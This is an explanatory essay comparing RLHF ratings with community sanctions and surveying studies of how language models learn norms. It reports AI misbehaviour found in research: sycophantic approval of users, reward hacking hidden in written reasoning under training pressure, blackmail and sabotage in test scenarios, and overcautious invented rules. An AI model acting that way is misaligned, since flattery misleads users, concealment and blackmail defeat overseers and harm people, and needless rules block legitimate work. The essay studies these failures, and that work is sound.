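The reward model uses raters' choices as evidence of what they want. But the language model is then trained using the score only as a reward. If some kind of answer earns a high score without being what the raters wanted, training will push the model towards it.

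A community's sanctions differ from ratings in several other ways.

| | Ratings in RLHF | Sanctions in a community |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Paid raters, users, or a model that imitates them | Neighbours, colleagues, victims, sometimes officials |
| Whether those affected have a say | Only if they happen to be the rater | Often, if the community gives them standing |
| Whether the judgement is public | Raters usually judge alone | Others often see it or hear about it |
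| Whether anyone gives reasons | Raters may write some, but the model can't answer them | Sometimes, and the offender can reply |
| Whether judges must agree | No, training fits the overall pattern of choices | Not formally, but a sanction nobody else supports is weak |
| How long the consequence lasts | Until developers train the model again | Until people forgive or forget |

Community sanction isn't always better than training on human ratings. On the ward where staff mock anyone who answers the call bell, the residents have no more say than the man's brother has in RLHF. Colleagues who show disapproval through silence also give no reasons. A rating can have a more reliable effect than a scolding, because it changes every copy of the finished model. But the care worker can apologise and win back her colleagues' trust, while a model has no relationship with its raters to repair.

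A less obvious difference is how each process handles disagreement. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In RLHF, such disagreement just brings the scores of two answers closer together. In an office where people disagree about whether it was all right to leave the milk out, someone will probably bring it up. Hadfield (2025), in the talk *Alignment is social*, uses this example to argue that such conversations are institutions with their own rules about how to argue. These conversations produce a shared judgement that nobody could have found by asking each colleague separately and adding up the answers.

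Publicity matters for a related reason. Hadfield thinks people decide what to punish partly by predicting what others will punish, so they look to a source they know everyone else consults, such as the elders or a court. A rater working alone has less need for such a source, though the developer's written guidelines give all the raters one.

### Preferences and the standards of a role

Players who wanted a penalty can still accept that the referee was right to refuse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should likewise follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy individual preferences. They also argue that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

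They argue first that a rater's choice records her preference but not the reasons and values behind it. She might pick one answer because it is kinder or shorter, even though she thinks the other is right about who was at fault. Giving each answer a single score also requires assuming that she can rank any two answers. Someone who values both honesty and comfort may be unable to say which answer is better overall, but the reward model will still give each one a number.

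Adding up many people's choices makes this worse, because it mixes judgements about whether an answer meets a particular standard with judgements about which answer people like best overall. Preferences also change with time and setting. The man may want comfort tonight and wish next month that someone had told him to apologise.

A defender of RLHF could accept nearly all of this and ask raters a different question, such as which answer a good adviser would give, and the formula would work just as well. Developers already do some of this. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to consider whether answers were truthful and harmless as well as helpful. The objection therefore applies more to what raters judge than to the method of comparing answers.

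Negotiating standards for a role is also hard. The staff on the bad ward also share an idea of their role, and it includes being slow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including everyone with a stake, which would bring in the residents, but people would still disagree about how to apply the standards they had agreed on. Hadfield makes much the same criticism of training models on written principles, since a constitution that promises due process means little without courts to decide what counts as due process.

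### Approval from the person who asked

A man who let his brother down is a poor judge of whether he did wrong, because he wants the answer to be no. If his approval of a model's answer counts as a good rating, training may teach the model to tell people they were right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the verdicts of 11 models with those of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. Across these posts and two other collections of requests and statements, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

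The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which a Reddit poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The people who later walked past the rubbish took no part in the conversation.

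The 51% figure shows that the models often disagreed with the community's verdict, but not that they did so to please anyone. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts, and the top comment stood in for the community's view. The community had blamed the poster in every post in the sample, so a model choosing at random would have cleared half of the posters. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on posts from the same forum and found that they cleared, on average, 42% of the posters whom the community had blamed, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

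A better test is to tell the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs of posts. If a model clears whichever party is asking, its verdict is probably decided by who asks. The paper also found that sycophancy differs between a model's ordinary chat interface and the connection that programmers use. Cheng and colleagues used the programmers' connection for GPT-4o, so their rates may not match what its chat users saw.

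They also tested how approval affects people in an experiment where 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the 2025 version of the paper, participants also rated the approving model's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The approving model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

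However, neither version was meant to judge fairly, and nobody discussed their conflict without an AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from blame making them more apologetic. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the same replies came from a person, and the effects did not differ significantly. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm, although the friend may later have to face the other person in the conflict.

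All of this fits the idea that rewarding models for pleasing users makes them sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any. An accident at OpenAI is closer to a direct test. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the ratings may not have been the only cause.

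Paying outsiders to rate answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. *ELEPHANT* found that preference datasets used in post-training also rewarded sycophantic behaviour. This is less surprising given that a paid rater reads the man's account of the move but not his brother's. A community that knew both brothers would have more information, which is one reason to collect judgements from many communities as well as from individual raters.

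### Punishing the admission

Developers also reward models automatically, for example when a program the model wrote passes its tests. Models sometimes learn to earn these rewards without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. A model might, for instance, write a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. The model's written reasoning can reveal that it is taking such a shortcut.

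Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training pressure on the written reasoning itself. Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

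If shortcuts increased as much as those signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though these are only two runs.

If a grader that can read the reasoning gives less reward to attempts that mention a shortcut, training will make attempts that use one without mentioning it more common, even if the model never intended to deceive anyone. Misleading reasoning can also have other causes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models, trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model, learned to hack while writing reasoning about genuinely solving the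 problem. One possible explanation is that the penalty kept their reasoning close to the honest-sounding reasoning the original models would have written.

Children also learn to hide what adults punish. In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee published a study of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most children at both schools peeked. Those at the punitive school were much more likely to deny it and better at keeping up the lie when the experimenter asked what the toy might be.

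Adults do much the same at work. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital units and found, contrary to her expectation, that better-run teams recorded more of them. She concluded that nurses on those teams were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses in units with punitive managers kept quiet about theirs.

Concealment seems to be a common result of punishing something that the punisher can learn about only from the offender, so it doesn't show that a learner lacks a human upbringing. Communities have found ways around this, such as being more lenient with people who confess. American pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule, for example, can usually avoid a penalty. Developers could similarly avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which would mean leaving some admitted shortcuts unpunished so that the model keeps admitting them.

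## Whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from sanctions

Ratings change a model only while its developers are training it. A finished model that joins a new group has to learn from the other members' reactions, as the care worker did with the armchair. In 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether language models can do this by putting them into small simulated communities whose norms they could not have read about.

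Both studies used arbitrary norms to make sure that the models learned them from sanctions and not from their training text. A model may have learned from stories to join the back of a straight queue in a simulated café, but if it queues in a zigzag, it almost certainly learned that from the other customers.

### What arbitrary norms do for a group

Real communities have many such norms. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

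One man in an Awá village makes his arrows too long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system asked to learn arrow-making from the Awá might skip every step that doesn't help an arrow fly, including steps that matter socially.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that rules like these, though seemingly wasteful to enforce, let members find out whether people are still willing to enforce norms at all. In their simulation, 100 agents meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair is the potential victim of an outsider, who breaks a rule unless the other agent, the bystander, is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. With a share *θ* of punishers, the average gain is *θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1, so agents benefit from membership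 only if more than half the members are punishers. If the rule is arbitrary, the potential victim neither gains nor loses, but both agents still find out whether the other is a punisher.

The agents have to estimate *θ* from what they see. An agent that starts as if it had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers puts *θ* at 0.6, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers its estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. An agent that starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also puts *θ* at 0.6, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers its estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4. It may then leave a group worth staying in.

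Arbitrary rules let these uncertain agents observe more while little is at stake. When 90% of meetings concerned arbitrary rules and signaling that one was a punisher barely reduced an agent's payoff, about three-quarters of the uncertain groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members punished, arbitrary rules helped agents leave sooner, as they should. But when agents already had a confident and correct estimate of *θ*, arbitrary rules only reduced their payoffs.

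The simulation assumes that each agent punishes either every breach or none. But a real colleague who objects to your shoes may say nothing about a stolen wallet, in which case her enforcement of the dress code is poor evidence about whether theft will be punished.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that practice may be another benefit. Their agents learned to collect berries by trial and error. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, so the agents had trouble working out which berry had harmed them. The researchers then made eating the poisonous berries taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, who earned 15 points for punishing it. The punished agent lost 35 points.

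Agents got better at avoiding the poison with the taboo, and better still when the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. The harmless berry gave the group more practice at enforcement, because an agent that has learned to spot and punish offenders over one berry can do the same over another. The researchers built in the reward for punishing, so the simulation can't explain why people bother to punish.

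### How an ideal learner would use a sanction

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a newcomer should learn from what she sees. Suppose tea has just been served in the lounge. The care worker sits down in the armchair by the window, and the conversation stops. She can think of three rules that would explain this, and she considers them equally likely. Assume that exactly one of them is in force, and that conversation stops 80% of the time when someone breaks it and 10% of the time when nobody has.

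Sitting down would have broken the armchair rule or the staff rule in the table below, but not the tea rule. So she multiplies the probabilities of the first two rules by 0.8 and that of the tea rule by 0.1, then rescales all three to add up to 1. A few minutes later a colleague sits down on a dining chair, and everyone goes on talking. The chance of this would be only 20% under the staff rule, but 90% under either of the others.

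| Candidate rule | At first | After the silence | After the colleague sits down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The armchair belongs to one resident | 33% | 47% | 74% |
| Staff don't sit down in the lounge | 33% | 47% | 16% |
| Nobody sits down before tea is served | 33% | 6% | 9% |

The silence nearly ruled out the tea rule but left the armchair rule and the staff rule equally likely. The colleague's act, which nobody sanctioned, made the armchair rule 4.5 times as likely as the staff rule. A newcomer who paid attention only to sanctions would have missed this evidence.

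Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that works in a similar way, although the agents in their experiments never sanction one another. It assumes that the others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. If an agent that likes apples walks past a tree full of them, a norm against taking those apples would explain why. For each candidate norm *ν*, the learner calculates

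*P*(*ν* | action) ∝ *P*(action | *ν*) × *P*(*ν*)

where *P*(action | *ν*) is proportional to exp(*Q*), and *Q* is the value of the action to an agent that keeps the norm.

The learner had a list of 68 candidate norms and watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. When five norms were in force, it became at least 95% sure of 83% of them on average. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it was this sure of were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody had a chance to break the supposed rule. Sanctions therefore wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

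It also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay the agents that cleaned the river, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it. The learner ended up assigning only a 40% probability to this duty existing, because it mistook a rule that was hard to follow for one that didn't exist.

So even a learner that reasons systematically will believe in some norms that don't exist. This learner also had the advantage of a list of candidate norms, while the care worker has to think of the armchair rule herself.

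### NormGym

Li and colleagues built NormGym, which puts a model in a small grid world with five to nine other agents that follow simple programs. The model has an errand, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving. On each turn it can move one square or wait. The community has one hidden norm from a library of 50. Some norms restrict where agents may go (such as forbidding the left-hand door). Others govern timing (such as moving only on even-numbered turns), the shape of the queue, or who gets what (such as a rule that agents in orange shirts must leave by one door and those in green by another).

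Agents can break the norm, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one turn. The model loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm and earns 10 for each of its two goals. It has 200 steps to learn the norm, and after each step it writes down its best guess at what the norm is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the model can see another agent being sanctioned.

The researchers then keep the model's last guess unchanged and give the model new errands in which the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm. The table gives results for the café where the models had learned the norms. "Goals reached" gives half credit for completing only one goal.

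| | Places | Timing and procedure | Queues | Sharing out | Joint success, all norms | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 99.7% |

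Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. In new places, such as a bank or a library, Claude's joint success fell only to 51.3%, so most of what it had learned wasn't tied to the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so the main difficulty here was finding out what the norm was. In the simulated homes described earlier, by contrast, models often broke norms even after reading them.

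The paper also reports 88% joint success for people, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is 1 − 0.59⁴, or 88%. This calculation assumes that all the norms are equally hard and that each attempt either succeeds or fails completely. The average person may have done much better than 41%, but the published figure is also consistent with Claude doing better than most people. Li and colleagues say they included people mainly to check that the task was possible.

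### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after other agents broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. By contrast, most of the people said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

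In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents moved that close 173 times without a sanction. Even if the community had overlooked 90% of breaches, the chance of seeing no sanction in 173 of them would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million. The model dropped this rule only when it was penalized itself.

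How the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this pattern. According to the prompts in the paper, the model's own sanctions appeared in the text and stayed in its memory, while other agents' sanctions appeared only as red crosses in the current picture. A model that overlooked a cross or didn't mention it in its reasoning would lose the information on the next turn. But this can't easily explain the 173 moves, because the model could read the other agents' positions for the last ten steps, which would have included about 30 of these moves at any time. Researchers could test the explanation by recording everyone's sanctions in the same way and seeing whether the gap closes.

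The models' final guesses also included rules that nobody enforced. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split the guesses into separate rules, and 43% of Claude's rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one case, Claude correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but added a required exit route and areas to avoid. An agent that avoids a few extra squares can usually still finish its errand, so it may never discover that these rules are unnecessary. The Bayesian learner was overcautious in much the same way.

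Li and colleagues also trained programs that had no language and learned only from rewards and penalties. Each program practised a single norm for a million steps. The two versions had joint success rates of 8.0% and 12.7%. They waited on about 55% of turns, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing but wait. When the researchers removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, the programs reached almost all of their goals but usually broke the norm. Any learner that treats sanctions only as something to avoid risks becoming inactive, because doing nothing is a safe way to avoid them.

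### Training a model to look for norms

Practice might help if models are bad at learning norms from sanctions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small Alibaba model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four training exercises and rewarded correct answers in each.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after training | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
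| No training | | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an efficient move that keeps the norm | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved a lot on every exercise, including with norms it hadn't practised, but little of this improvement carried over to joining a community. The best result, 13.7%, was 7 successes in 51 test episodes, which is too little data to be sure that combining two exercises works better than using one. After training, the model still hardly changed its guesses when other agents received sanctions.

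The new norms were also similar to the old ones. For example, a model that had practised leaving by the left-hand door might face a norm about leaving by the bottom door. In this experiment, the training didn't help one small model much, but larger models might gain more.

### A community that stops answering

In Wynn and colleagues' study, the community sanctions offenders by withholding help. Two copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and follow one of 48 norms about how to write. A message might have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, end with the invented word "klomble", or use "drendal" in place of "and". Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, joins them as a newcomer. If its message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer more questions correctly. Otherwise they write only "No response."

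Each run covers 50 questions. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the run goes on. It isn't told that the community has a norm, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others won't engage. It therefore has to infer that the refusals are sanctions, whereas the models in NormGym were told that there was a norm to find and that a red cross meant a breach.

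When the researchers gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten discussions, it mostly failed to follow the norms. Replacing it with a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem. The researchers then added a separate step in which a model edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four kinds of editor:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the way the others write.
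- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the community answered with messages that it ignored.
- Theory of Mind also estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

The editors helped considerably. Direct Edit did best overall, with newcomers following the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. In a smaller test on six norms, having the Theory of Mind editor also consider what the others thought of the newcomer barely helped, raising its success from 20.0% to 21.1%.

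Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a component designed for learning norms. However, the instructions for three of the four editors mentioned a norm or a rule to be found, while the newcomer's did not. Adding a sentence about a hidden rule to the newcomer's instructions would show how much of the improvement came from knowing there was something to look for.

Some of the failures probably had little to do with learning. Newcomers followed norms 61% of the time when the norm required only inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it required an exact count. A model may have learned that it must use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The instructions for the Contrastive editor also called for plain text without special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. This may be why it never followed some of them. Other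 norms were easy to follow by accident, including the one newcomers followed most often (66% of the time), writing at least three paragraphs.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits unrelated to the norm. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also habitually used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind editor inferred that every message must contain all four and made up purposes for them, such as using the star for secondary points in lists.

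This was typical. The better an editor followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many editors copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Editors that attended to sanctions copied somewhat less. Written descriptions that included the true norm often listed the habits too, so the problem wasn't only careless editing.

Copying everything is a sensible strategy when it has no downside. A newcomer that can't tell which of four features the community requires is certain to get an answer if it includes all four, but has only a 25% chance if it picks one at random. Direct Edit's instructions also told it to match the patterns in the transcripts, so its copying is weak evidence about whether it can recognise a norm.

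The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying these habits would use up much of the word limit. A newcomer that understood the norm could have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji, much as preschoolers copied fewer useless steps when those steps used up materials. Instead, both correct answers and norm-following fell sharply for nearly every combination of editor and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the editing models, both fell by more than half.

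Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the models went on copying, because the falls were largest for the combinations that had copied most before. That is plausible, but the longer habits, such as beginning a message with fourteen lines of verse, may also have made the norm harder to spot, because an emoji is easy to miss in that much text.

### Comparing the results on copying

Li and colleagues ran a similar check in NormGym and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and also gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade certain doors. In one of those cases, it apparently took the other agents' habitual pauses as a sign of rules about queuing and giving way.

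| | Li and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with another model editing its messages |
| Norms | Eight that the model had already followed perfectly | Norms that newcomers often failed to follow |
| Who has the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| Sanction | A red cross straight after the act | A refusal to respond to a whole message |
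| Instructions | Work out the community's norm | From "match the transcripts" to "find the simplest rule" |
| Measure | Success at the task, and the stated norm | How often the newcomer copies any habit |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than those in the debate study, and the researchers tested it only on norms it was already good at. Its evidence was also clearer, because a red cross follows a single move, whereas a refusal could be a reaction to any feature of a long message. Any of these differences could explain why the model seemed less easily misled.

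But the measures also differ, and the NormGym check could have missed a lot of copying. For norms about timing, the other agents habitually left by the same door. The model's errand already required a particular door, so unless the two doors happened to match, the model couldn't copy the habit without failing the errand. For the remaining norms, the other agents paused after every move. A model that paused too would have been slower but could still have counted as a complete success.

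The two papers agree more closely about the rules that models infer. Claude's guesses in NormGym included many rules that nobody enforced, even without planted habits, and the editors' descriptions in the debate study had the same fault. The models often found the norm but didn't work out which other regularities they could ignore. Researchers could settle how much copying stronger models do by putting GPT-5.6 Sol into the debate community and counting its copied habits in the same way.

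### What the simulated communities leave out

Both communities had norms that never changed and members who enforced them without fail. Real people overlook many breaches, disagree about others, and sometimes frown for unrelated reasons. These complications would probably make learning harder, so success in NormGym wouldn't guarantee that a model could learn the norms of a care home.

In other ways, a norm might be easier to learn in a care home than in these tests. A newcomer there can ask a colleague what she did wrong. She also knows that people get attached to particular chairs, which language models' training text describes too. The tests deliberately use arbitrary norms to remove that advantage, so they may underestimate how well models would learn a norm that resembles ones in their training text. Developers have also released stronger models since these studies, and those models may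 score higher.

We also can't tell from these results whether the models' weakness comes from learning norms through text. Neither study varied the models' initial training or reported how well the average person does on the same task.

Nothing the newcomer does in either community harms anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in 2018 that an AI system might treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important. This would work well enough until following all the rules became very burdensome, at which point the system should give up the arbitrary ones first. If a visitor faints beside the window, the care worker should help her into the armchair, whoever it belongs to. A model could get a perfect score on both tests and still fail to help her.

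## Training that could supply what text lacks

More information about norms wouldn't help a model that calls blackmail unethical and then attempts it, but it may be all a model needs if it keeps sitting in an armchair that by custom belongs to someone else. Researchers have proposed several kinds of further training, most of which address only one of these problems.

### Text that gives reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of an AI facing similar temptations and trained the model on only those in which the AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little.

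It helped much more when they told the AI in the transcripts to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, then deleted these instructions before training. The resulting transcripts contained more of the AI's ethical reasoning. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

| Further training on | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
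| Nothing | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also ran automated audits for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on these audits, and the model trained on advice did best. A developer who trains on cases like the test may therefore hide a problem without fixing it.

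The boys in Ross Parke's study also resisted the forbidden toys better when they had heard a reason. But the presence of reasons can't explain all of the improvement here. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, although the drafts presumably contained reasons too.

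Some of the improvement might also come from models recognising that they were being tested. Anthropic published the scenarios after the models had finished pretraining, so the models couldn't have memorised them, but the temptations could still have looked like a test.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble pretraining text, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't aimed at blackmail and many showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later training with rewards. However, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they think themselves, so the good conduct may belong partly to a character that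 the model doesn't always play.

Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results with ten specific faults, including deception and sycophancy. AI agents devised the training. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

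These findings are compatible, because a model that has learned to deceive less on one test may well deceive less on another without its character improving in general. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that already had public tests, which many failures of character don't have.

A model would not learn about the armchair from any of this text. Claude wrote most of the text that Kutasov and colleagues used, guided by Anthropic's constitution, so training on it mainly changes how a model uses norms it already knows. A model has to learn unwritten norms from people.

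### Ratings from more people

Developers could ask a wider range of people to rate answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. They concentrated on controversial subjects and didn't tell participants what a good answer looks like. They linked each rating to the rater's profile so developers could see who disagreed with whom instead of only averaging the ratings.

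Varied raters can't teach a model much if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who says she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time. A rater who sees four independent replies has only about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of seeing at least one that is religious. If none is, a rater who prefers a religious reply can't express that preference.

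When the researchers sampled four replies to everyday questions, an average of 15% of the sets across models included one with traditional values. They also showed carefully varied replies to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found wide disagreement within every country. Nearly all the English replies from 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

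Simply asking one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. The researchers then trained models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary samples expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about as often as chance, while those trained on the varied replies did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Another model acted as the rater in this experiment, so the results show what models can learn from the data but not what people would choose to teach them. Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

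Existing surveys offer a cheaper way to reach more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 pairs of replies to invented users, with one reply in each pair reflecting the survey participant's beliefs and the other contradicting them. The researchers then trained separate copies of a small Llama model for Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

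On a different measure of national culture, the training reduced the distance between each model and its country by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). People in three of the countries compared replies from trained and untrained models, and judged the trained model's more typical of their country about 66% of the time. The result for Brazil, taken on its own, could have been chance. The researchers picked questions on which the two models differed most, so ordinary users might notice a smaller change.

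The five trained models still resembled one another far more than the countries do, and preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries. The data can't be the main reason, because a simple program could identify which of the five countries a participant came from 78% of the time using only the invented replies. A different training method preserved 30% of the variation. So training meant to stop models from making societies too similar can bring back that familiar problem.

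These methods mostly address whose values a model expresses. The survey covers subjects such as family, work and religion, but has no questions about reading a newspaper in a restaurant. A rater comparing two written replies isn't reacting to anything the model has done to her.

### Records of real sanctions

Online communities have already recorded millions of sanctions, but copies of the web mostly leave out the comments that moderators removed. Developers could add these comments to the training data and train a model to predict, from a comment and its context, whether a particular community would allow it.

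Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues showed in 2019 that such records are useful. Their system, Crossmod, combined programs trained on past removals from 100 Reddit communities. When four moderators reviewed a sample of comments it had scored, Crossmod identified what they would remove with 86% accuracy. The moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments it flagged, yet 98% of those were still online.

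The comments came from existing threads, which moderators may already have cleaned up, so the last figure doesn't measure the share of bad comments that moderators miss. It does show that a comment's survival is weak evidence of approval. Suppose moderators remove 20% of the comments they would object to and 0.1% of the rest. A model that predicted these rates perfectly would give an insulting comment an 80% chance of staying up, which could be misread as permission. But it would also rate the insult as 200 times more likely to be removed than an acceptable comment, so a developer who knew that moderators miss many bad comments could still learn a lot from its predictions.

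Moderation records would be more useful if they included the reasons for removals. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, and the difference may arise because moderators explain more to people who seem willing to listen. Still, a model trained on explained removals would not have to infer which feature of a post led to its removal.

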